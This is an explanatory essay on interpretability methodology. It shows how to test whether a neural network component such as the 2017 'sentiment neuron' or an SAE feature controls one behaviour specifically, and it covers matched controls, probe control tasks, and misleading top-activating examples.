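# Testing whether one component of a neural network controls one behaviour and nothing else

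## What it means to say that one component controls one behaviour

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and nobody decides in advance what each intermediate number should represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines those numbers to find out how a network produces its behaviour. Many of its findings are claims that one part of the network is responsible for one behaviour. A well-known early example is the "sentiment neuron", reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a model at OpenAI to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and they described it as "a single unit which performs sentiment analysis". They concluded that this unit held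 almost all of the model's information about sentiment, and they could make the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the unit's value.

The phrase "sentiment neuron" can hide five different statements:

1. The neuron responds to sentiment.
2. The neuron responds to little else.
3. The neuron carries most of the network's information about sentiment.
4. The network uses the neuron to produce sentiment.
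5. Changing the neuron changes nothing else.

A component can respond to one kind of input without responding only to that kind. Suppose a neuron's value rises on favourable reviews, and also on all reviews of books, favourable or not. Someone who tested it only on reviews of kitchen goods would wrongly conclude that it responds only to sentiment. A component's selectivity is the extent to which it responds to one kind of input and not to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) borrow the term from neuroscience in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*.

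A highly selective neuron may still carry very little information. For example, a neuron that activates only when a reviewer demands a refund responds only to negative sentiment. But most negative reviews never mention a refund, so the network must store the rest of its information about sentiment elsewhere.

A network can hold information that it doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a successful probe does not show that the network depends on the property, because a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

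A network can also depend on a component that serves all its tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits, the sets of parts that matter most for a task, in five language models and six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. Setting a task's circuit to zero usually hurt the task more than zeroing a random set of the same size. But zeroing another task's circuit hurt the task about as much as zeroing its own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. These circuits were made of large parts, including whole blocks of neurons; circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

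Showing that a change to a component affects nothing else is meaningful only if the change has a measured effect on the behaviour in question, since changing a neuron that does nothing also affects nothing else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) separates efficacy, whether an intervention alters the target property, from specificity, whether it alters only that property, and divides specificity into three kinds. Some researchers call specificity "locality" or "selectivity", but in work on probes "selectivity" means the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels. It helps to use "selectivity" only for what a component responds to and "specificity" for what happens when someone changes it.

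The two also require different evidence. A researcher can learn what a neuron responds to and how much information it carries by observing the network as it runs, but must intervene to learn whether the network uses the neuron and what else depends on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention shows only that changing the component changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the component is *the* mechanism. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that a researcher can find a neuron with a causal effect and still not know what operation it performs.

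### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron, or unit, is one number that a network computes on the way to its output. If a layer has d neurons, their values on a given input form a list h = (h₁, …, h_d). A direction is a weighted combination of these values, w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d, which researchers can read or change as a single quantity. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A component can be a neuron, a direction, one of the features described below, or a set of any of these.

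Researchers turned from neurons to directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks. The overlap causes little interference as long as most concepts are absent from any given input, because two concepts can interfere only if they occur together.

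Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with A in the direction (1, 0), B in the direction (−1/2, √3/2) and C in the direction (−1/2, −√3/2). The network scores a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adding the results, so a concept present on its own scores 1. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves A's score at 1 but lowers B's and C's to 1/4, so nobody can use this neuron to suppress B without also suppressing C. Removing the direction of B instead works better, because B's score drops to 0 while A and C each keep 3/4 of theirs. Two behaviours are entangled in a component when changing that component cannot change one behaviour without changing the other. Choosing a better component may reduce entanglement without eliminating it.

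Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild h as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and most of the z's are zero on any one input. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt h plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), that pushes the z's towards zero. An SAE feature is a direction together with its z. Features rarely correspond to single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) sampled features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that 82% of them had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their best-matching neuron.

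Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity. Some polysemanticity may also be only apparent. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank" rather than combine two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared sentences in nine models and found that neuron activity overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they expressed the same meaning in different words. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on such words still blended their senses, so features should be tested in the same way as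 neurons.

### The test in symbols

Researchers mostly use three interventions to test whether a component controls a behaviour. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from an unrelated input. Patching, or interchange intervention, gives the component the value it takes on another input, and the researcher observes whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds to the component's value, or holds it fixed, while the model runs.

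Write M for the network, M(c, α) for the network after an intervention of strength α on component c, and m_b for the score on behaviour b. The effect on b is

E_b(c, α) = m_b(M(c, α)) − m_b(M).

When b is the target behaviour T, the size of this number is the efficacy. When b is a control behaviour k, one that ought to stay the same, the number is a side effect. The researcher then measures the same quantities for a matched control r, a component of similar size or location that the researcher picks without regard to the target, at a strength β chosen so that

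E_T(r, β) = E_T(c, α).

Component c is specific to the target to the extent that |E_k(c, α)| is small for every control behaviour k, and smaller than |E_k(r, β)|.

Control behaviours can be near to the target behaviour or far from it. If the target is review sentiment, grammar, topic and arithmetic are far controls because they have no evident connection with it. Subjectivity, emotional tone and star rating are near controls, and each needs a careful definition because some near behaviours *should* change with the target. A more positive review normally comes with more stars, so a change in the predicted rating could count as success. A narrower, usable control is whether the model can still repeat the number of stars printed above a review. Similarly, subjectivity can be defined as the share of sentences that state an opinion, and emotional tone as how heated the writing is, whether positive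 or negative. The test material must also let these properties vary independently. Joshi and colleagues point out that if every change in the data affects both sentiment and topic, no method can recover them separately.

The figures below are invented. In this example, a language model writes favourable continuations half the time, and turning up its sentiment neuron raises this to 80%. All entries are changes in percentage points.

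| Behaviour | Sentiment neuron | Matched control, same strength | Matched control, equal efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable sentiment (target) | +30 | +6 | +30 |
| Subjectivity (near) | +4 | +1 | +15 |
| Emotional tone (near) | +12 | +2 | +14 |
| Star rating repeated correctly (near) | −3 | −1 | −12 |
| Grammar (far) | −1 | −1 | −18 |
| Staying on topic (far) | −1 | −1 | −14 |
| Arithmetic (far) | 0 | 0 | −9 |

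At the same strength, the matched control, a component chosen without regard to sentiment, appears harmless only because it has so little effect. Shifting sentiment by 30 points with the control badly damages the grammar, and the neuron clearly does less harm. The exception is emotional tone, where the neuron does 12 points of damage, almost as much as the control's 14. On these numbers, "sentiment neuron" is too specific a name, and the neuron may well also be tied to how heated the writing is.

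Barez and colleagues reduce such a table to one score, the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of all the effects, including the one on the target. The neuron scores 30/51, or 0.59. The matched control scores 0.27 at equal efficacy but 0.50 at the same strength, where the efficacies differ, so comparing the two at the same strength would have made them look nearly alike. The score also depends on which behaviours are listed. Without the three near controls, the neuron's score rises to 30/32, or 0.94, and no longer reflects its effect on emotional tone.

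*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why the matched control matters. It steered two models with a direction for one task and with comparison directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the task's direction had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparisons exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task's direction had an effect of 0.544, but three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175 in the Qwen model, so a researcher who had tried only that comparison would have wrongly reported that the effect was specific to the task's direction.

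Matching directions by length is crude, because pushes of equal length can disturb the model's outputs by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show that a small push of length c along a direction v causes a disturbance of about ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F records how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. They match directions by the disturbance measured on neutral prompts, then compare effects on the target. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also holds the damage fixed and compares the gain. He looks for the largest change in the target that keeps losses on three tests of general ability within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, using the pessimistic end of each uncertainty range. Using the pessimistic end is worth copying, because a real side effect can easily go undetected on a small test set.

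Ablation has no adjustable strength, so researchers usually match ablations by the number of parts removed. Ait Hou and Hwa removed neurons that distinguished one sense of a word. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32, respectively. Random removal therefore changed perplexity on the target sentences by at least as much, though in the opposite direction, which makes the 0.55 rise less impressive than it would look alone.

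### From a vague claim to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a hypothesis of this kind more precise, using neurons that are selective for some feature as their example. They begin with a very weak version, that such neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions. The equivalent for review sentiment is that the sentiment neuron is the basis of how the model handles opinions. No result could contradict that claim, because "basis" is undefined.

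Their weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. For example, if sentiment matters for predicting reviews, some neuron should track it. This prediction can fail, but it is too easy to satisfy. In a network with 4,096 units and no sentiment neuron, a test that wrongly passes one unit in a hundred would still report about 41. The prediction also sets no baseline and does not account for other reasons such a neuron might exist.

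The average version adds a causal claim. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy. For example, setting the review model's sentiment neuron to zero should make the model worse at judging sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos report that Donnelly and Roegiest tried this in 2019 and found minimal impact. The prediction is concrete, but a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence for the claim, because damage to almost any important part of the network could cause one.

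Under the strong version of the claim, ablating neurons selective for a feature should reduce accuracy on inputs that contain the feature, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. For sentiment, the harm should fall on opinionated passages and grow with how closely each ablated neuron tracks sentiment. If the network instead relies on selectivity spread across neurons, removing a sentiment direction that combines many of them should do more harm than removing a single neuron, such as the well-known sentiment neuron.

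Leavitt and Morcos say that this version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems too generous, because both experiments remove something, and removal mainly tests necessity. The version also covers little about side effects beyond its restriction to inputs that contain the feature. A claim of specific control needs the further prediction that, at equal efficacy, intervening on the sentiment neuron will disturb subjectivity, emotional tone and the other control behaviours less than intervening on its rivals will.

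Researchers have to name the rival explanation in advance because the same number can count for or against a claim, depending on the comparison. Suppose ablating the neuron lowers accuracy by 8 points. On its own, that looks like support for the claim. But if removing the spread-out direction lowers accuracy by 20 points, the comparison favours the rival, and a researcher who had never planned the second experiment would not have found out. Choosing the comparison afterwards is also risky, because with thousands of neurons, many possible directions and any number of control behaviours, some comparison will make the preferred claim look good. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes trying a series of measures and dropping each one that fails as a search, and denies that its eventual success is evidence. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis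 for much the same reason. A claim that misses its threshold has then failed, and researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one.

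## Whether the sentiment neuron predicts sentiment better than other neurons

If one neuron holds nearly all of a network's information about sentiment, its value alone should separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones almost as well as the values of all the neurons together. Radford and colleagues made this comparison in 2017, and it remains the best-known evidence for the sentiment neuron.

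### How the neuron came to light

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of network that updates a running summary of its input after each byte. The summary consists of the values of the network's 4,096 units. The network trained for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were favourable.

To find out what the model had learned about sentiment, the team ran it over labelled reviews and recorded the units' values at the end of each review, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds up the results and calls the review favourable if the total is high enough. They used an L1 penalty, as SAEs do, but applied it to the sizes of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment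 neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, looked closer and found one that was highly predictive by itself.

A single threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a set of IMDB film reviews, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The team based its claim that the unit held almost all the sentiment information on this gap of 0.58 points. Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, used the network that OpenAI had released and found a similarly small gap on Yelp reviews. Treating a review as favourable whenever the unit's value was above zero gave about 93.67% accuracy, compared with 94.86% for the best classifier he trained on all the units.

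Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it praised a hammock and a pair of trousers, and at −1 it complained about blank packages and broken products. OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment. But the team published only about a dozen samples and no measurements. They did not count how many samples had the intended sentiment, fix any other unit for comparison, or check whether fixing the unit affected grammar or topic. Some of the negative samples contained positive sentences, and one opens with "Great little item." The team suggested this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

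### What the other neurons know

The 0.58-point gap shows that the other 4,095 units add little to a sentiment prediction that already uses the sentiment neuron. They could still contain plenty of information about sentiment if it duplicates the neuron's, just as a second thermometer in a room gives the temperature but adds almost nothing to the first.

Write Y for a review's sentiment, S for the value of the sentiment neuron and R for the values of the remaining units. The total information about Y can be split in two ways:

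I(Y; S, R) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; R | S) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; S | R).

I(Y; S) is the information S gives about Y, and I(Y; R | S) is the information R adds once S is known. The 2017 result suggests that I(Y; R | S) is small. Finding out whether I(Y; R) is also small requires testing the other units without the sentiment neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), using the released network and four sets of reviews. They trained one classifier on all the units, another on every unit except the sentiment neuron, and a third on the sentiment neuron alone. The figures are percentages of test reviews classified correctly.

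| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points, so the other units hold nearly all the sentiment information that a classifier of this kind can use. The table also shows that the neuron looks better on IMDB, the dataset used in the famous 2017 comparison, than on the three datasets of shorter texts. The neuron alone trails the full set of units by 0.82 points on IMDB, but by 3 points or more on the other three. On the Stanford dataset, it makes about 40% more mistakes than the full set of units.

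Donnelly and Roegiest also concluded that the neuron sometimes makes the classifier worse, because accuracy on the Stanford set rose by 0.11 points without it. This is weak evidence, because if they used the standard test set of 1,821 sentences, as their percentages suggest, the rise is a net gain of only two correctly classified sentences.

### One hundred neurons against one

In a different experiment, which produced their most quoted result, Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each set. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford set. This confirms that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network, but comparing 100 units with one is uneven, because many poor predictors can combine into a good one.

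Suppose that a unit's value averages μ on favourable reviews and −μ on unfavourable ones, with random noise of standard deviation σ that is independent between units. The sign of one unit then gives the right sentiment with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding n units multiplies the signal by n but the noise by only √n, so the sign of the sum is right with probability Φ(√n μ/σ). If μ/σ is 0.12, one unit is right 55% of the time and the sum of a hundred is right 88% of the time, about the same as the sentiment neuron. Noise in a real network is partly shared between units, so the gain would be smaller, but a random set could still predict sentiment better than the sentiment neuron even if none of its units predicted it well alone.

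A fair comparison uses the same number of units on both sides. For example, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) compared removing groups of 9 and 10 units from another LSTM with removing the same number of random units. The sentiment neuron is a single unit, so the fair comparison is with each of the other units individually.

Donnelly and Roegiest also compared the sentiment neuron with other units by training a separate classifier on each one. They reported that some single units rivalled the sentiment neuron, while many others predicted sentiment poorly. Luck cannot explain the strong rivals, because if all the other units were useless, the luckiest would score only about 54% on 1,821 sentences. However, they showed the accuracies only in a plot, without numbers for the runners-up, so the sentiment neuron may still be the best single predictor by a small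 margin.

The L1 penalty may explain why these rivals did not stand out in 2017. If one unit's value is always 0.9 times another's, the two carry identical information, but the classifier needs a weight about 11% larger to get the same contribution from the smaller unit, which makes the penalty about 11% larger too. Training will therefore put all the weight on the larger unit. A plot of the weights will show a single spike, even though the two units predict sentiment equally well.

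Chada noticed some smaller spikes in the weights. When he fixed one of these units, number 801, at −1, the network wrote a passage that began "This is the greatest movie ever!" One sample is weak evidence, but it suggests that the original experiment should have included fixing other units.

### How much the classifier contributes

Classifiers with many inputs have a further advantage over a single threshold, because they can learn part of the task. Suppose a group of units records which words a review contains, but not whether those words are favourable. A classifier trained on labelled reviews can learn that "superb" usually appears in favourable ones, and so predict sentiment well from units that do not represent it.

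In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the internal values of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" got the adverb tag, it kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can only learn them word by word.

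A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

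Control tasks can also reverse a comparison between two parts of a network. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%). But the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task was larger in the second layer (31.4 points) than in the first (26.0 points). The first layer's small lead may simply reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

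This consideration favours the sentiment neuron in the review network. A classifier with one threshold cannot memorise a vocabulary, so its 92.30% accuracy on IMDB must come almost entirely from the neuron. A classifier on 100 random units has 100 weights to adjust and might be learning to combine information about words into a sentiment prediction. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run a control task, so it is unknown how much this learning contributes to the classifier's accuracy.

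Random labels for individual reviews would be useless as a control task, because no review appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not use memorised labels on the test data. The labels would have to be tied to something that recurs, such as the product or the last word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state is. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. AUC is the probability that a classifier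 ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For reviews, one could shuffle the sentiment labels among reviews of the same product.

Researchers disagree about how much control tasks prove. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike natural language, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the information a control task requires. A network that stores the identity of each word already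 provides much of that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the network's help, so that a probe that needs to memorise a lot gets a worse score. A low score on Hewitt and Liang's measure is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it does not prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network.

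### Scores that depend on the test material

A component can also predict well on ordinary test data by responding to something that merely correlates with the target. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, and in a second version "Terrible". On the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One extra word barely changed accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are much longer, but ten extra words reduced it to 50.30% with "Wonderful" and 53.17% with "Terrible".

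The problem came from reading the units only at the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole review instead, accuracy on the altered Stanford sentences stayed at about 89%, but accuracy on the original sentences fell from 91.76% to 88.03%. The classifier used every unit, so the experiment does not show how the sentiment neuron behaves by itself, but it suggests that the network's final state reflects the latest opinion more than the overall verdict. Radford and colleagues had suspected something similar when their method did relatively worse on long documents than on single sentences.

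In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. The feature mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

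### Whether the network uses the neuron when it writes

Leavitt and Morcos cite Donnelly and Roegiest's study as an ablation with minimal impact, but Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the network itself. They then trained a new classifier, which could learn to use other units instead. Removing a unit from a network without retraining it leaves the other weights tuned to that unit's presence, even if the same information is available elsewhere. The study therefore shows that the neuron's information is redundant, but not whether the text the network generates depends on the neuron.

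Researchers have directly tested how individual units in LSTMs affect grammar. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes setting each unit to zero in turn, then checking whether the network still matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) also compares each unit with the others, counting it as important only if the effect of removing it is more than three standard deviations below the average for all 1,300 units. In Italian networks, removing three units brought gender agreement close to chance on sentences with nouns of different genders. Networks can therefore depend heavily on a few units, though the network containing the sentiment neuron may or may not do so.

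The work that comes closest to testing the sentiment neuron's effect on writing used a retrained copy of the network. Such copies often develop a sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained one and found a unit that strongly predicted sentiment, but with the opposite sign from the original. In a student project, Denk (2018) found no sentiment unit after training on 200,000 reviews but found one in a network trained on 20 million. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained the network at its original size and reached similar accuracy using all the units together, but gave no figures for any single unit.

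In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues built on Puri and colleagues' code. They gave the network 1,000 real reviews from each of two websites and had it write 20 new reviews in response to each, with or without the sentiment neuron fixed at +1 or −1 to match the original's sentiment. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, judged whether the new reviews had the same sentiment as the originals. Human raters scored a smaller sample for fluency on a five-point scale.

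| | Amazon, neuron free | Amazon, neuron fixed | Yelp, neuron free | Yelp, neuron fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the right sentiment | 63.2% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Fluency | 3.21 | 3.47 | 3.04 | 2.88 |

Fixing the neuron raised the success rate by 7.5 points on Amazon reviews, but the difference on Yelp reviews was within the margin of error. On both websites, nearly three in ten reviews still had the wrong sentiment, which is hard to reconcile with a "direct dial". Fluency rose slightly in one case and fell slightly in the other. Adelani and colleagues did not fix any other unit for comparison, so even the Amazon result cannot show that this neuron controls sentiment better than other units do. A neuron that predicts a behaviour well may not control it well, and in a study of tool use in language models, prediction did not single out the neurons that steering did.

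### Single features in newer models

Today's language models are transformers, in which sentiment lies mostly along a single direction, according to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, and researchers now tend to ask whether an SAE feature predicts a concept better than its rivals. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features with several baselines in eight models. They used four tasks: two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. In Gemma 2 9B, the average accuracies with a standard SAE were:

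| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single feature | 62.7 |
| 20 random features | 47.1 |
| 20 best features | 79.8 |
| 100 best features | 83.9 |
| All of the model's activations at that layer | 86.4 |

The averages put the single feature at some disadvantage, since one number can hardly separate several news topics or emotions. Still, the random sets did far worse here than in the review network, even though each had twenty features and was compared with only one. SAE features are inactive on most texts, so a random set usually carries little information, whereas LSTM units nearly always have a value that a classifier can use. Beating random features is therefore a much easier test than beating random neurons.

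The dense probe, a classifier with access to the full activations, performed best in all eight models. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. On 113 datasets, they compared classifiers built from up to 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with standard methods applied to the full activations. The SAE classifiers did better on only about 2% of the datasets.

A claim about a single feature can hold even if a dense probe predicts better, because the probe can combine that feature's information with all the rest. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this point about a physics model. A probe on all 256 dimensions predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single feature passed the study's tests for that error. The probe's result shows that the information is present, and the gap between the probe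 and the best feature indicates how much of that information the feature misses.

A harder comparison is with features that are mostly random rather than learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. They then used classifiers to predict concepts, including sentiment, from a few selected features. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features each, and with that many, some will predict almost any concept well even if their directions are mostly random. A search through thousands of features for the best predictor of sentiment therefore needs a matching search on a partly random SAE, followed by a comparison of the best feature from each on reviews not used in either search.

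## Whether "sentiment" describes the component better than rival descriptions

A neuron that detected only words of praise, such as "great" and "love", would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fairly accurately. The name "sentiment neuron" is a hypothesis about when the neuron is active, and testing it requires text for which a rival description predicts different activity.

At least two other descriptions of the 2017 neuron are plausible besides "sentiment". Radford and colleagues read the units only at the end of each review, so their accuracy figures fit "positive sentiment at the end of a review" just as well as "positive sentiment". Donnelly and Roegiest misled a classifier that used all the units by adding the word "Wonderful" to short reviews, so some of what looks like sentiment may be a record of recent words of praise.

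### Precision and recall

To test a description, a researcher picks a value above which the neuron counts as active, then has people or a language model mark which passages fit the description. Precision is the share of passages activating the neuron that also fit the description. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of passages fitting the description that also activate the neuron.

In this invented example, a neuron is active on 200 of 1,000 passages from reviews. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high.

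| Description | Passages that fit | Neuron active on these | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 400 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Praise words | 250 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| End of a review | 100 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

"Positive sentiment" has the highest precision, but a broad description can easily get high precision. The description "text", for example, would score 1. "Praise words" is almost as precise and misses far less, so it describes this neuron better.

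The most informative passages are those on which the descriptions disagree. Suppose the neuron is active on only 20 of the 180 favourable passages that contain no praise words (11%), and on 10 of the 30 passages that contain praise words but are not favourable (33%). Both results support the praise-word description, but 30 passages are too few to settle much, since the true rate for the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

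Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If a share π of passages fit the description, and the neuron is active on a share f of the passages that don't fit, then

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

For praise words in the table, π is 0.25 and f is 0.04, which gives the precision of 0.85. In news articles, where perhaps 2.5% of passages contain praise words, the same R and f would give a precision of only 0.30. The neuron would behave as before, but most of the passages that activate it would contain no praise words.

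### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often describe a neuron by reading the ten or twenty texts on which its value is highest. For the neuron in the table, these might all be closing lines like "Absolutely love it, great buy!" These lines are favourable, contain praise words and end a review, so all three descriptions fit every example. The examples also can't be used to measure recall, because they include no text on which the neuron is inactive.

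Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly this method can mislead. They looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The Quora questions that gave the neuron its highest values asked what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

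The same study included a matched control. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had selected them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, and only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns in top sentences are therefore real in a sense, but they aren't evidence that a neuron is special, because random directions produce them about as often.

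Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar internal values, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to another. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported almost three times as many per direction as another.

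Some patterns were more stable. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion may not affect neurons that promote one particular next word, especially if their top examples come from several kinds of text. The sentiment neuron has not been tested much on different kinds of text. Donnelly and Roegiest tried it on four datasets, but all four consist of reviews.

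### Minimal pairs

Ordinary reviews seldom separate sentiment from praise words, so researchers have to write texts that do. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one relevant respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. For each description, the table gives the predicted change in the neuron's value from the first text to the second.

| First text → second text | "Positive sentiment" | "Praise words" | "End of a review" |
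|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "The zip is great" → "The zip is not great" | Falls | Same | Same |
| Sarcasm: "Great, it fits" → "Great, it leaks" | Falls | Same | Same |
| Quoted praise: "The advert said 'superb'. It broke" → "The advert said 'kettle'. It broke" | Same | Falls | Same |
| Position: "I love this kettle" as the last line → as the first line | Same | Same | Falls |

If adding "not" to a positive sentence lowers the neuron's activation, the word itself might be the cause, rather than the change in sentiment. The test therefore also needs pairs such as "The zip is bad" and "The zip is not bad", where the activation should rise if the neuron tracks positive sentiment. The researcher should measure the activation at the end of each text, because nothing marks "Great, it leaks" as sarcastic before its last word. A neuron that passes on negation but fails on sarcasm may track the literal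 sentiment of the words rather than the reviewer's opinion.

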